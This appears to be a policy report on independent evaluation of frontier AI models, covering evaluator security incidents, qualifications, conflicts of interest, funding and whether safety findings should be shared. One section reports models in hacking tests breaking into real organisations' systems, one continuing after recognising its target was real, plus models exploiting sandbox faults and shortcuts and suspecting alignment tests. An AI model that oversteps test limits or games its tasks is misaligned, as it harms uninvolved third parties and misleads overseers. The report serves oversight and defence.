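There is little evidence about the risks of giving evaluators access, and most examples involve other kinds of outsider. The closest is Meta's release of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, after which the complete model appeared on a public file-sharing network. The form of access mattered a lot, because Meta sent out the model itself. A researcher who could only query it on Meta's servers couldn't have leaked it so easily.

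### An evaluator's own security record

METR has published more about its security than most evaluators. In February 2026 it described a policy with six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information that only a few staff may know. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model they mean. Only the researchers testing that model can see its answers. New staff practise deflecting awkward questions, and METR warns them about less obvious leaks, such as betting on a prediction market or telling someone that METR doesn't have access to a certain model.

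These precautions mostly address people talking too freely and colleagues looking at what they shouldn't. The two incidents that METR (2026) disclosed in August had other causes. In March, when the window for its four-company assessment closed, an attacker got into a server that a METR researcher had set up for personal use. A fault in the researcher's software had silently disabled the login check. The attacker took a key to publicly available models and used it for three weeks, consuming about $600,000 worth of credits. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR received no bill that would have alerted it, and it was used to heavy traffic and odd errors from its own tests.

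In May, METR learned that hackers, apparently motivated by money, were targeting it and might be looking for access to frontier models. They probed its public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up passwords. At about the same time, METR had accidentally left open a route into a database of unpublished results, which was supposed to hold nothing sensitive but included some output from sensitive models. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. The attackers had tried the same route in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or read any private data.

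METR calls both incidents near misses and believes that nobody obtained sensitive information. Its security consultants checked the March findings. It has since hired a head of security, separated its public systems from its internal ones and begun watching for unusual use of its keys. METR deserves credit for publishing this, and the absence of similar reports from other evaluators is no evidence that they are safer. METR is one of the best-known evaluators and holds secrets from several leading developers, yet it took weeks to notice one intruder and needed a stranger to point out a serious flaw. A developer reading the account could reasonably conclude that an evaluator's written policy is weak evidence of how secure it is.

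### When the model gets out of the test

Hurel and colleagues focus on people who misuse access or make mistakes with it. They mention models that misbehave on their own, but that isn't one of the seven categories. This turned out to be a serious gap two months after they published.

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack in July 2026 prompted Anthropic to review its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company examined 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the real computer systems of three organisations. Irregular, an outside evaluator, provided the environment for the runs. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

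The models mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. One carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest of the three stopped. Anthropic and Irregular noticed nothing at the time, and neither did the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach.

Two more disclosures followed on 4 August. UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. OpenAI (2026) announced that two outside testing partners had found cases of its models acting beyond the intended limits of a test. In all these tests, the testers used models with reduced safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. Such access makes a test informative, but it also makes a mistake in the set-up more dangerous, and the people harmed may have nothing to do with AI testing.

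Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and later resumed them on stricter terms, described in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It has asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to these terms. By default, the test must run in a sealed environment with no internet access, which the tester must verify before each evaluation. The instructions must state what the model may and may not touch, and a monitor must watch each run live and stop it if the model exceeds those limits. Testers should also check that the task can be solved, because a model that can't reach its target will often look for another way. OpenAI is revising its own rules on isolation, passwords, monitoring and when to stop a test, according to Collab365's *OpenAI tightens controls after third-party cyber evaluation incidents*, a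 brief secondary account.

Running a capable model with few safeguards is dangerous whoever does it, so these incidents do not justify keeping testing in-house. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from OpenAI's own environment. When Anthropic reviewed its internal tests, it found that models had exploited various faults in its sandboxes, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere. Still, every additional organisation that runs a capable model with few safeguards has to set up its environment correctly every time.

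### Ten holders or a hundred

A simple calculation shows why numbers matter. Suppose that several organisations hold the same secret, such as a set of dangerous test questions, and that each has a 1% chance of leaking it in any year. Each then has a 99% chance of keeping it. If the risks are independent, the chance that all *n* organisations keep the secret for the year is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times, and the chance of at least one leak is

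1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each organisation with access independently had a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% for ten organisations and about 63% for a hundred. The 1% is only an illustration. Nobody has published a reliable leak rate for evaluators, and METR's two near misses aren't enough to estimate one.

The 63% figure assumes that leaks are independent, but organisations often use the same cloud services and software, so one flaw could expose many of them together. In an extreme case, all hundred depend on a single system that has a 1% chance of failing, and have no other weaknesses. The chance of any leak is then 1%, not 63%, but if the system fails, all hundred leak at once. This hardly matters if they all hold the same secret, since one leak is enough to lose it, but if each holds a different developer's secrets, a simultaneous leak would be a disaster for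 the whole industry.

The formula also gives every holder the same chance of a leak. Suppose nine organisations each have a 0.1% chance and the tenth, which is careless, has a 10% chance. The total is about 11%, nearly all of it due to the tenth. Excluding that organisation would reduce the risk more than making the other nine safer. The chances also aren't fixed, because a well-known pool of secrets may attract attackers who would have ignored its members separately.

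The calculation doesn't account for how serious a leak would be. A leaked summary score might embarrass a developer, while a leaked copy of a model could let anyone use it without safeguards. It also leaves out the harm that sharing may prevent, for example if an eleventh evaluator found a dangerous flaw that the first ten had missed. But it does show that better security could allow wider sharing. If each organisation's yearly chance of a leak fell from 1% to 0.1%, a hundred of them could hold the secret at about the same total risk as ten do now.

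### Interfaces, enclaves and visits

The surest way to keep evaluators from leaking a secret is to let them use it without giving them a copy. With a controlled interface, the model stays on the developer's servers and the tester sends instructions to it. Besides ordinary queries, the interface can offer probabilities, fine-tuning or selected activations, so it can support some grey-box and white-box tests. The developer can also limit each account to what the test requires, record what the tester does, and have the account expire automatically, which directly addresses access persistence.

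An interface protects the model's weights better than it protects knowledge about the model. Anyone who can send enough queries may be able to train an imitation on the answers, and any internal values the interface returns can reveal parts of the design. The interface also does little to protect the tester's secret questions, which arrive on the developer's servers. Developers can promise not to log them, as several told the Future of Life Institute they did, but the tester has to trust them.

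Secure enclaves are meant to protect both the developer and the evaluator. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer that hides its contents, even from the machine's operator. In principle, the developer puts in the model, the evaluator puts in the questions, and only the agreed results come out. Google DeepMind's August pilot, in which the company could not see the evaluator's prompts, had a similar aim. Researchers are also working on zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical technique that could let a developer prove a result came from a particular model without revealing the model.

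Neither technique is ready for routine use on frontier models. Charnock and colleagues write that such tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently and be easier to operate. Enclaves, for example, still require everyone involved to be online at the same time. Apollo Research expects isolated environments to make white-box testing compatible with security, but leaves the technical details to researchers. Some problems would remain even if the engineering were perfect. An enclave can't prevent an agreed result from revealing something about the model, or prevent an evaluator who works for two rivals from remembering what the first one's engineers said.

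Evaluators who need interviews or internal documents usually visit the developer. Other industries manage such visits with supervised reading rooms, escorts and background checks. METR's investigators worked this way at OpenAI. The documents stay in the building, and the developer can stop a visit at any time.

An evaluator who works on site and leaves without a copy adds far less to the risk of a leak than an organisation that keeps one. But on-site work protects the developer much better than the evaluator, who may have to run secret tests on the developer's computer. It also takes up the time of the developer's staff, who have to prepare the material, supervise the visitors and answer their questions. A developer can host only a few evaluators before a release, far fewer than it could send a file to.

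## What should qualify an evaluator, and who should pay?

If a developer can host only a few evaluators before a release, someone has to choose them. Several groups have proposed criteria, but Kalkar and colleagues find that nobody has yet settled what a certified AI evaluator must be able to do or set up the institutions to check it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes the wider business of checking AI systems as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Even a highly skilled evaluator may soften a report about a company it depends on.

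### Four sets of criteria and their authors

Evaluators themselves wrote AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Conrad Stosz of Transluce and colleagues, including staff of METR and the auditing organisation AVERI, produced it for the AI Evaluator Forum in 2025. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), the conditions cover access to models, pay that depends on the outcome, and recusal. Anyone who directly owns shares in the company under evaluation, or whose immediate family does, should stay out of the work. The conditions that evaluators publish under AEF-1 help readers judge whether the evaluators were free to do the job properly, but not whether they were competent. Kalkar and colleagues turn to forensic science for ways to test competence.

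The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the big developers approach outside testing. It asks assessors for rigorous methods and expertise in the risk they are testing. Assessors should also prove they can handle information securely before they get privileged access, and should then receive "only the minimum information necessary". The forum values independent judgement but has no rules on payment or shareholdings. It allows a company's own staff to do some open-ended assessments, if they are separate enough from the team that did the original testing. Assessors must report their results thoroughly, but nobody has to publish them.

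The forum also distinguishes three jobs that call for different people. Some assessors check the developer's own tests, for example by asking whether a hacking exercise measures real offensive skill or only puzzle-solving. Others test the model with their own methods. A third group lends the developer knowledge it lacks. A university virologist might be excellent at helping design a biology test, but she would then be a poor choice to judge it.

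OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) sets standards for the work but leaves open who may do it. Evaluators should state what claim a test supports, describe the software that lets the model use tools and keep track of its progress, report the budget, and check for anything that could distort the score. One of OpenAI's examples shows how much a result can depend on the evaluator's care. When METR tested GPT-5.4, the first results suggested that the model could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers found that it had passed some tasks by exploiting shortcuts, and METR's estimate fell to about 6 hours.

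OpenAI says it gives evaluators access to a model's reasoning where they need it to look for deception. It wants reports to include full details of the method unless security or confidentiality prevents this. But its playbook has no criteria for independence or payment, which is a notable gap because OpenAI's own models are being tested.

The playbook also gives evidence that competence depends partly on money. In one of UK AISI's hacking tests, raising the token budget (the amount of text a model can process) from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. An evaluator that can't afford long runs may therefore underestimate a model, even if its staff are good.

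*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes the most demanding requirements. Its lead author was Miles Brundage of AVERI, and his many co-authors came from organizations including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, several universities and an AI insurance company, though not all of them endorse every claim. The paper proposes that auditors have deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, if necessary by forming a consortium. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, and anyone moving between an AI company and an auditor, in either direction, would face a cooling-off period. The company's board and executives would receive the full report, as would regulators in some cases. The public might get a summary or a redacted version.

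The paper also defines four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which express how much confidence an audit justifies. They are easy to confuse with Charnock and colleagues' AL1 to AL3, which describe how much access a tester has.

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly vouch for a particular system. The paper recommends this level as a starting point for frontier AI generally.
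- **AAL-2** gives auditors more non-public information, makes them less reliant on the company's word, and extends the audit to risks across the whole company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **AAL-3** and **AAL-4** demand still more verification, and neither is feasible yet. Only at AAL-4 could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company.

Even the best auditor working today, then, can't promise that the company hasn't misled it.

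The proposals differ most on access, and each favours its authors' interests. The developers' forum wants to give assessors the minimum access necessary, while the would-be auditors want to see model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power and records of the company's decisions, and to interview its staff. The two sides might still agree on a particular audit, because a thorough one may need all of this access, but under the forum's approach the developer decides what is necessary.

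### Where conflicts of interest come from

Payment is the most obvious source of bias. Kalkar and colleagues compare today's arrangements with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies that rated their securities and could try another agency if the first didn't give them a top rating. An AI developer that chooses and pays its evaluator could shop around in the same way.

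Refusing payment helps, but it isn't enough to make an evaluator independent. METR took no money from OpenAI for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but it still relies on developers for access. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor might worry, "Is my business going to dry up?" after an unfavourable report.

Evaluators can't easily avoid shareholdings. They recruit some of their best technical staff from AI companies, and Koivula and Tlaie point out that former employees usually can't sell their shares right away. AEF-1 would keep these people from working on their old employer's models, which they may understand better than anyone else on the team. A small evaluator could be left without anyone who knows where to look for problems in those models.

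Evaluators also leave for jobs at developers. An evaluator who hopes to do so has reason to be agreeable, and a cooling-off period would weaken that incentive. But it would also make evaluation jobs less attractive to people who may later want to work at a developer, and the field already struggles to find staff.

Disclosure forms won't capture some ties between evaluators and frontier companies. Kalkar and colleagues cite work by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, on the "cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and the companies' staff, who often have friends in common and similar ideas about which risks matter. An honest evaluator who owns no shares in a company and takes no fee from it might still overlook a risk because nobody in their circle takes it seriously.

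These rules only partly cover the ties of Goodfire, the interpretability company that OpenAI admitted in November. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, invested in Goodfire in 2025. AEF-1's recusal rule, as Kalkar and colleagues describe it, applies to individuals who own shares in a developer, but here a developer owns part of the evaluator. Readers of a critical Goodfire report on OpenAI's models might reasonably want to know about Anthropic's investment. A takeover by OpenAI would create the opposite conflict, starting when the two companies began discussing a price, because Goodfire's staff would then be examining the models of a likely future employer.

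Goodfire is also helping to improve the models it studies. Kalkar and colleagues would ban verification organisations from selling repairs or advice to companies they assess. Their precedent is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an American law that bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to their clients. OpenAI isn't presenting Goodfire as that kind of auditor, but it would be a problem if people later cited the work as independent evidence that OpenAI's models were safe.

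### How far financial auditing is a guide

Financial auditors read confidential books and publish a conclusion that strangers rely on, which is roughly what people want from AI evaluators. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* argues that much of the structure for this already exists. An international standard called ISAE 3000 covers assurance work outside ordinary financial audits, and separates the party that commissions an examination from the party being examined. A regulator can commission the examination. BABL AI sells audits, so it has an interest in this view, but it is right that nobody needs to reinvent the basic roles.

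The hard part is deciding what the auditor should check. An accountant compares a company's books with detailed existing rules, but an AI evaluator often has to devise a test and then show that it measures the right thing. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, published by Fathom, which campaigns for licensed AI verifiers, explains that the same input can produce different outputs, so a single pass proves little, and that a system that passed last month may behave differently today. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading lab's model releases at about two months, so a yearly audit could easily describe a model the company has already replaced.

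Unlike a set of accounts, an AI model may also recognize that it is being examined. In one Apollo Research experiment described in OpenAI's playbook, GPT-5.5 showed moderate or stronger signs of suspecting an alignment test in 52% of samples, although it still answered correctly.

An evaluator of frontier models also has only a handful of possible subjects, whereas a large accounting firm has thousands of clients and can withstand losing one. Even a broad client base doesn't guarantee independence. Koivula and Tlaie recall that Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud there.

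The supervision of auditors may be the most useful part of financial auditing to copy. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the work of firms that audit listed companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar non-profit body that could revoke an AI auditor's accreditation. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) had earlier suggested that a European taskforce should vet, approve and periodically review outside evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues also use the American board as a model for funding evaluations, because listed companies must pay fees to support it. The comparison is weaker here because those fees fund the board, while the companies still hire and pay their own auditors.

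### Too few evaluators

Evaluators have begun to raise money quickly. According to CNBC, METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Commitments may cover several years, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round.

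These organisations are still tiny. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the companies it assesses employ thousands. More money won't immediately produce more experts. The Frontier Model Forum found few organisations able to do rigorous and secure assessments, and few people who know a subject such as biology in depth and also know how to draw out a model's abilities.

Developers' staff time is a bottleneck too. The companies don't seem to have published how many hours an outside evaluation takes them, but the forum's report suggests where the time goes. For outsiders to repeat a test, the company's staff have to provide a nearly identical version of the model and document everything from the exact prompts to the scoring. A review of the company's overall safety argument works best as a continuing discussion with the people who wrote it, who are likely to be busy just before a release.

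By a rough calculation, places run out quickly. Suppose four developers each release a model every two months, or 24 models a year in total, and a proper evaluation takes 20 working days. One team has about 250 working days a year, so it could evaluate at most 12 models, even if it spent no time writing new tests. Evaluating every model separately for hacking, biology and deception would take at least six teams, and each developer would host three teams for about half of every release cycle.

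In these conditions, evaluators with a right to evaluate models must still wait in a queue, and the order of the queue matters as much as the rules for joining it. People can reasonably disagree about the order. The first evaluator to examine a neglected risk may discover more than a third hacking team would, but the forum notes that confidence grows when independent teams reach similar conclusions by different methods.

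The order in which models are evaluated currently depends on private deals between developers and evaluators. Smaller developers may have to wait while the best-known evaluators work for OpenAI or Anthropic. In Europe, the Code of Practice excuses a developer from external evaluation if it can't find a qualified evaluator after a reasonable search. A shortage of evaluators can therefore leave a risky model untested even when everyone acts in good faith.

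### Who pays, and who then chooses?

The quickest arrangement is for the developer to pay an evaluator that it chooses. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it would embed staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to test its safeguards and its models' behaviour. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because, it says, the work is important and urgent, but it thinks that in the long term funding "should come from pooled or government sources".

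Developers can pay for an evaluation without choosing the evaluator. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require a "skilled person" to review a financial firm. The regulator may appoint the reviewer itself or let the firm do so, and the firm has to pay either way. A similar rule for AI would suit a one-off investigation after an incident, when a regulator already has a reason to order a review.

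With philanthropic funding, evaluators don't need to take fees from developers. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, has invited proposals for research on evaluating models' capabilities, so a newcomer can apply without knowing anyone at an AI company. But an evaluator then needs money from a donor as well as access from the developer, and either can refuse. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropic money too unpredictable and too scarce to support the whole field. Donors also favour some risks over others.

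Governments can employ testers, as Britain does, or pay outside ones, and officials choose the testers in either case. The cost needn't fall on taxpayers. Since 1992 American drug companies have paid fees that fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed by the Department of Commerce. Public control is vulnerable to changes of government. Kalkar and colleagues suggest protecting the body that approves evaluators from political shifts, budget cuts and public-sector pay limits. Those pay limits would make it hard to hire people whom AI companies also want.

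Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund. Each leading company would contribute a share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, for instance 0.05%, so that the fund grew with the industry. At mid-2025 spending levels, that share would be roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, comparable to what large American companies pay for a financial audit. Four contributors would provide between $40 million and $200 million, enough to change the finances of a field in which METR raised $13.6 million in 2024.

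The fund, not the company under test, would choose and pay the assessor. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, which might ease competition-law worries about rivals pooling their money. Assessors would need strong internal security and a record of testing models for weaknesses. They would have to rotate off a company after a set period, and could report interference through a protected channel.

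Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to bring the founding companies together and provide the first money. That would be a practical way to start, but the fund would depend on goodwill from the companies it was supposed to check. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, shows how hard this dependence is to avoid. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the board for six years, so it couldn't take the money back after an unwelcome ruling. But the board still relies on Meta for more when the money runs out.

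Kalkar and colleagues would make contributions to a fund compulsory by law. Qualified evaluators would bid for each job with a detailed plan, and a committee whose members serve fixed terms would compare prices only among bids that were good enough. A company could challenge the committee's choice by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but couldn't pick a replacement. Part of the fund would be reserved for repeating tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. The evaluator would earn its fee by completing agreed stages, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults.

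This is the best of the options for separating payment from the choice of evaluator, though much of it has not been put into practice. It also needs a rule about access. A developer that disliked the fund's choice could supply documents slowly, or offer four days with a model when the plan called for twenty, and the fund could end up paying for an evaluation with too little access. Kalkar and colleagues would send such disputes to an arbitrator whose decisions bind both sides.

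### Would strict qualifications shut out newcomers?

Strict qualification requirements favour organisations that already meet them. If assessors must have a record of testing frontier models, they need access to those models to build one. Security rules may also require expensive systems and specialist staff. Connecticut's 2026 pilot scheme allows the state to approve no more than five verification organisations. If the state chose by experience, the best-known applicants would have a large advantage, and they could then use the work to extend their lead.

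Universities would struggle for different reasons from small companies. They have biologists and security researchers whom evaluators badly need, but many also have open networks and students who come and go, and strongly expect their staff to publish. An evaluator in a poorer country may also lack customers at home. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that only 30 of the 136 provisions it examined allowed for an independent third party, while 90 provided for self-assessment. The independent checks were mostly in financial supervision and data protection, so even these rules create little demand for people who can test a frontier model. Some of the jurisdictions, such as the United Arab Emirates, are rich, and demand is unlikely to be higher in poorer countries.

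The case for strict qualifications is that a bad evaluation can be worse than none. People may be careful with a model they know is untested, but a clean report from an incompetent evaluator can make them less careful. Top ratings on risky mortgage securities did damage before 2008 because investors trusted them. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) warns that current approaches to auditing standards "can be actively harmful". Low standards would also put careful evaluators at a disadvantage, because a developer free to choose could hire someone cheaper who asked fewer questions.

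Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different requirements. Applicants can show competence without years of experience. Forensic laboratories test their examiners on cases with known answers, sometimes mixed into routine work without the examiners' knowledge. An accrediting body could similarly plant a concealed behaviour in an openly available AI model and ask applicants to find it. A university team in Nairobi could take that test without any developer's permission, though it would still need money for computing. The compulsory fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose would include grants for new entrants, which could help pay for the computing.

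Approval could also be limited to particular kinds of work, as Kalkar and colleagues propose, so that a group excellent at testing AI tutors wouldn't need to know about hacking. They would also let small evaluators manage quality with written procedures and declarations of interest instead of a compliance department.

Security requirements are harder to relax, since one careless organisation can account for most of the risk of a leak. A newcomer without secure facilities could work on the developer's servers, or as a specialist subcontractor to an evaluator that has such facilities. Kalkar and colleagues would allow such partnerships as long as one lead organisation remained accountable. This would bring in expertise that the field needs, but the junior partner could have as small a role as Kenya's institute had in the 2025 joint test.

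## If safety knowledge is a public good, who should receive the results?

A developer can host only a few testing teams at once, but any number of people can read what those teams find. Researchers and international bodies often describe AI safety, or knowledge about it, as a "global public good", which seems to imply that safety findings should go to everyone. In economics, the term has a narrow meaning that supports sharing findings much more strongly than sharing models.

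### Public goods and clubs

The economist Paul Samuelson gave the modern definition of a public good in 1954. One person's consumption of it "leads to no subtractions from any other individual's consumption" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*). Economists call this non-rivalry. Bob and Sally can both enjoy the same symphony, but they can't both eat the same grain of rice. In 1959 Richard Musgrave added a second test, that no one can keep others from benefiting. For example, someone who pays for a streetlight can't stop the neighbours from using its light. Most economists now use "public good" only for things that pass both tests. A film in a cinema is a club good, because many people can watch it together but the cinema can turn away anyone without a ticket.

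Buchanan (1965), in *An Economic Theory of Clubs*, asked how many people should share a good. His main example is a swimming pool. Each new member reduces what the others pay but makes the pool more crowded. The club reaches its best size when the saving from one more member just offsets the added crowding. A pure public good never gets crowded, so another member can always share the cost without taking anything from the rest. In a later chapter, *Pure and Impure Public Goods* (Econlib), Buchanan adds that once such a good exists, excluding anyone from it is inefficient. He also calls the definition of a pure public good "highly restrictive".

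Safety findings pass Samuelson's test of non-rivalry, since one person can read them without leaving less for others, but they don't automatically pass Musgrave's test of non-excludability, because a company can keep a report private. An unpublished finding is therefore a club good, and becomes a public good when someone publishes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses radio to show that excludability can change. Broadcasters once couldn't easily stop people from tuning in, but digital technology now lets them. Calling safety findings a public good can't settle whether a company should publish them, because they fully become a public good only when published.

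### From "costs nothing to share" to "ought to be shared"

In September 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, issued its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* in Venice. The statement urges governments to cooperate on safety institutes, emergency preparedness and ways of verifying safety claims. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) compare it with three other documents and find that the four define the public good differently. The Venice scientists meant technical safety measures, while others meant scientific knowledge, the capacity to govern AI, or several of these together.

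Blomquist and colleagues separate the good itself, such as a world in which AI systems are safe and controllable, from the tools for achieving it. Some of the tools are rivalrous. Computing power, research money and skilled staff can't all be in two places at once. An evaluation is one of these tools, and people can benefit from safe AI without ever reading one, much as they benefit from low rates of infection without seeing hospital records. The argument for sharing findings therefore needs a premise about what readers would do with them. In full, it runs roughly as follows:

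1. One person's use of a safety finding doesn't prevent anyone else from using it.
2. Once testers have written up a finding, another copy costs almost nothing.
3. More readers would do some good with it, for example by fixing their own models, spotting errors or preparing for misuse.
4. It is wasteful to withhold something that would help others at no cost to anyone.
5. People ought not to waste useful knowledge, so they ought to share the finding.

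The weakest step in the argument is the inference that sharing a finding harms no one because copying it is free. Even a free copy may harm the developer's business, help an attacker or spoil a test. The conclusion is also vague about who can demand the finding. A developer could have a duty to share it without any particular person being entitled to it, just as no particular stranger can claim the unworn coat I ought to give away.

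### Ten developers and one test suite

Suppose a suite of safety tests costs $6 million to build and would be worth $1 million to each of ten developers. A developer that built it alone would lose $5 million, so none does. If all ten split the cost, each pays $600,000, for a net gain of $400,000.

But each developer would do better still if the others paid. If one drops out but can use the suite anyway, it gains the full $1 million, while the other nine pay about $667,000 each. If five drop out, the remaining five would each have to pay $1.2 million for something worth $1 million to each of them, and the project would collapse. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

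A club solves the free-rider problem by giving the suite only to those who pay, but this can exclude developers who would benefit from it. If an eleventh, much smaller developer valued the suite at $200,000, an equal share of the cost would be about $545,000, so it would not join. That $200,000 of benefit would be lost even though another copy would cost nothing. Charging the small developer $100,000 would leave everyone better off, as long as the larger developers didn't then claim that they couldn't afford the full fee either.

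Suppose the developers have run the suite on a new model and written up the findings. They can send the findings to another reader by email. Another testing team, however, might need 20 working days with the model, half of one engineer's time over those days and $200,000 of computing. Ten more teams would use $2 million of computing and 100 days of engineers' time, probably just before a release. The public-good argument therefore supports wide access to results, which are like a broadcast, much more strongly than wide access to models, which are like Buchanan's pool.

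The public-good argument gives some support to admitting more testers, because whatever they discover can benefit every reader. If a team costs $220,000 to host and can expect to find something worth $1 million to others, the developer should host it. But later teams will probably find less, once earlier ones have caught the obvious flaws, so each team, unlike a reader, has to justify the cost of hosting it.

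### When another reader isn't free

Information hazards are the most serious exception. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by the Canadian AI Safety Institute on the website of Canada's industry department (ISED), notes that some tests need detailed questions and answers about making weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. Publishing the details of successful jailbreaks would also give attackers instructions.

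Sharing a report can do more harm than good even when copying it costs almost nothing. Suppose, as an invented example, that a detailed report on a biology test is worth $100 to each of 10,000 readers, or $1 million in total. If each reader has a one-in-a-million chance of using it to cause $10 billion of damage, the expected damage is $10,000 per reader, or $100 million overall. Nobody knows the real probabilities. Hazards are usually a reason to remove details, and only occasionally a reason to publish nothing. In this example, most readers would probably get much of the benefit from a version without the questions and answers, and that version would be far less useful to an attacker.

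Charnock and colleagues suggest two ways of doing this when full transcripts contain hazardous information: redacting sensitive material that isn't central to the results, and restricting who can read the riskiest reports. Both are reasonable if hazard is really the reason for secrecy. In METR's four-company pilot, by contrast, companies could remove any non-public information about themselves.

Publishing test questions online creates a different problem, because later models may train on them. Anyone can copy a question bank, but wide circulation makes it less useful as a test. It is therefore rivalrous, which Samuelson's definition of a public good rules out. If the ten developers put their $6 million suite online, they might soon need to build another.

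ISED recommends withholding part of each dataset. If a model scored 90% on the published questions and 60% on similar withheld ones, testers would suspect that it had been trained on the published set. Developers can also use published questions to generate new training examples, so ISED thinks withholding will reduce the problem substantially only if the withheld proportion is large. How much to withhold is still in dispute. Evaluators can still publish the scores, because scores don't reveal the answers.

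Free riding is a weaker reason for secrecy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when people in laboratory games can pay into a shared pot, groups usually contribute 40% to 60% of the amount that would be best for them, and less as the game is repeated. The players are typically students, so the figures don't apply directly to companies, but Blomquist and colleagues expect a similar pattern in AI safety, where developers bear the costs and everyone shares the benefits.

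Still, some developers have enough at stake to pay alone. If the suite were worth $7 million to the largest company, that company would build it even if everyone else used it for free. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice must evaluate their riskiest models anyway, though they could respond to free riders by doing so less thoroughly. Keeping the findings secret protects the incentive to test, but it loses much of the benefit of testing. It is better to change who pays, for instance through the compulsory fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose.

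### Can efficiency create an entitlement?

If sharing a particular finding would do more good than harm, the developer has a reason to share it, but that alone doesn't give anyone a right to it.

Economists often ask whether a change is a Pareto improvement, meaning that it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few real policies meet this test. Publishing an unfavourable safety finding may not, since it could reduce the developer's sales. Under a looser test, named after John Hicks and Nicholas Kaldor, a change passes if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they actually do so.

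Under the looser test, a reader's claim depends on how much the developer would lose. If a finding is worth $3 million to readers, they have a claim to it when publishing costs the developer $2 million but not when it costs $4 million, although they need it just as much. The test could therefore keep the worst findings secret, because they tend to cost the most to reveal. An economist could fairly reply that sales lost to a safer rival are no loss to society as a whole. That resolves many such cases, but the claim still depends on a calculation that could come out differently next time, and someone with an entitlement shouldn't have to redo the calculation whenever they use it.

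The efficiency argument also doesn't account for who benefits. A technical report might be worth millions to other developers and nothing to the people most likely to suffer from a failure. Some philosophers and economists also deny that a benefit to others is enough to justify compulsion. The economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe objected to forcing people to pay for goods merely because others would gain from them, and a developer could object on similar grounds to being forced to share research it has paid for.

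The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson offers a different basis for access. She argues that a society should provide some goods, such as parks and schools, to everyone on public principles, because selling them would damage citizens' ability to treat one another as equals. If safety findings belong in that category, people are entitled to them as citizens, even if publishing them is somewhat inefficient.

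Efficiency can still be a good reason for legislators to create an entitlement. They might conclude that publishing a summary is nearly always worthwhile and require it in every case, so that readers don't have to prove its value each time. The entitlement would then come from the law, and the economic argument would justify passing that law.

### What the public should get

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies voluntarily promised to be publicly transparent about how they assess and manage risks, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share what they can't publish with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate" (quoted in Belfield, 2025, *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*).

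Under the commitment's wording, commercial sensitivity alone doesn't excuse secrecy, because the company has to weigh it against the benefit to society. However, the company does this weighing itself and decides whom to trust. The commitment names home governments, but other governments, rivals and business customers qualify only if the company considers them trusted actors.

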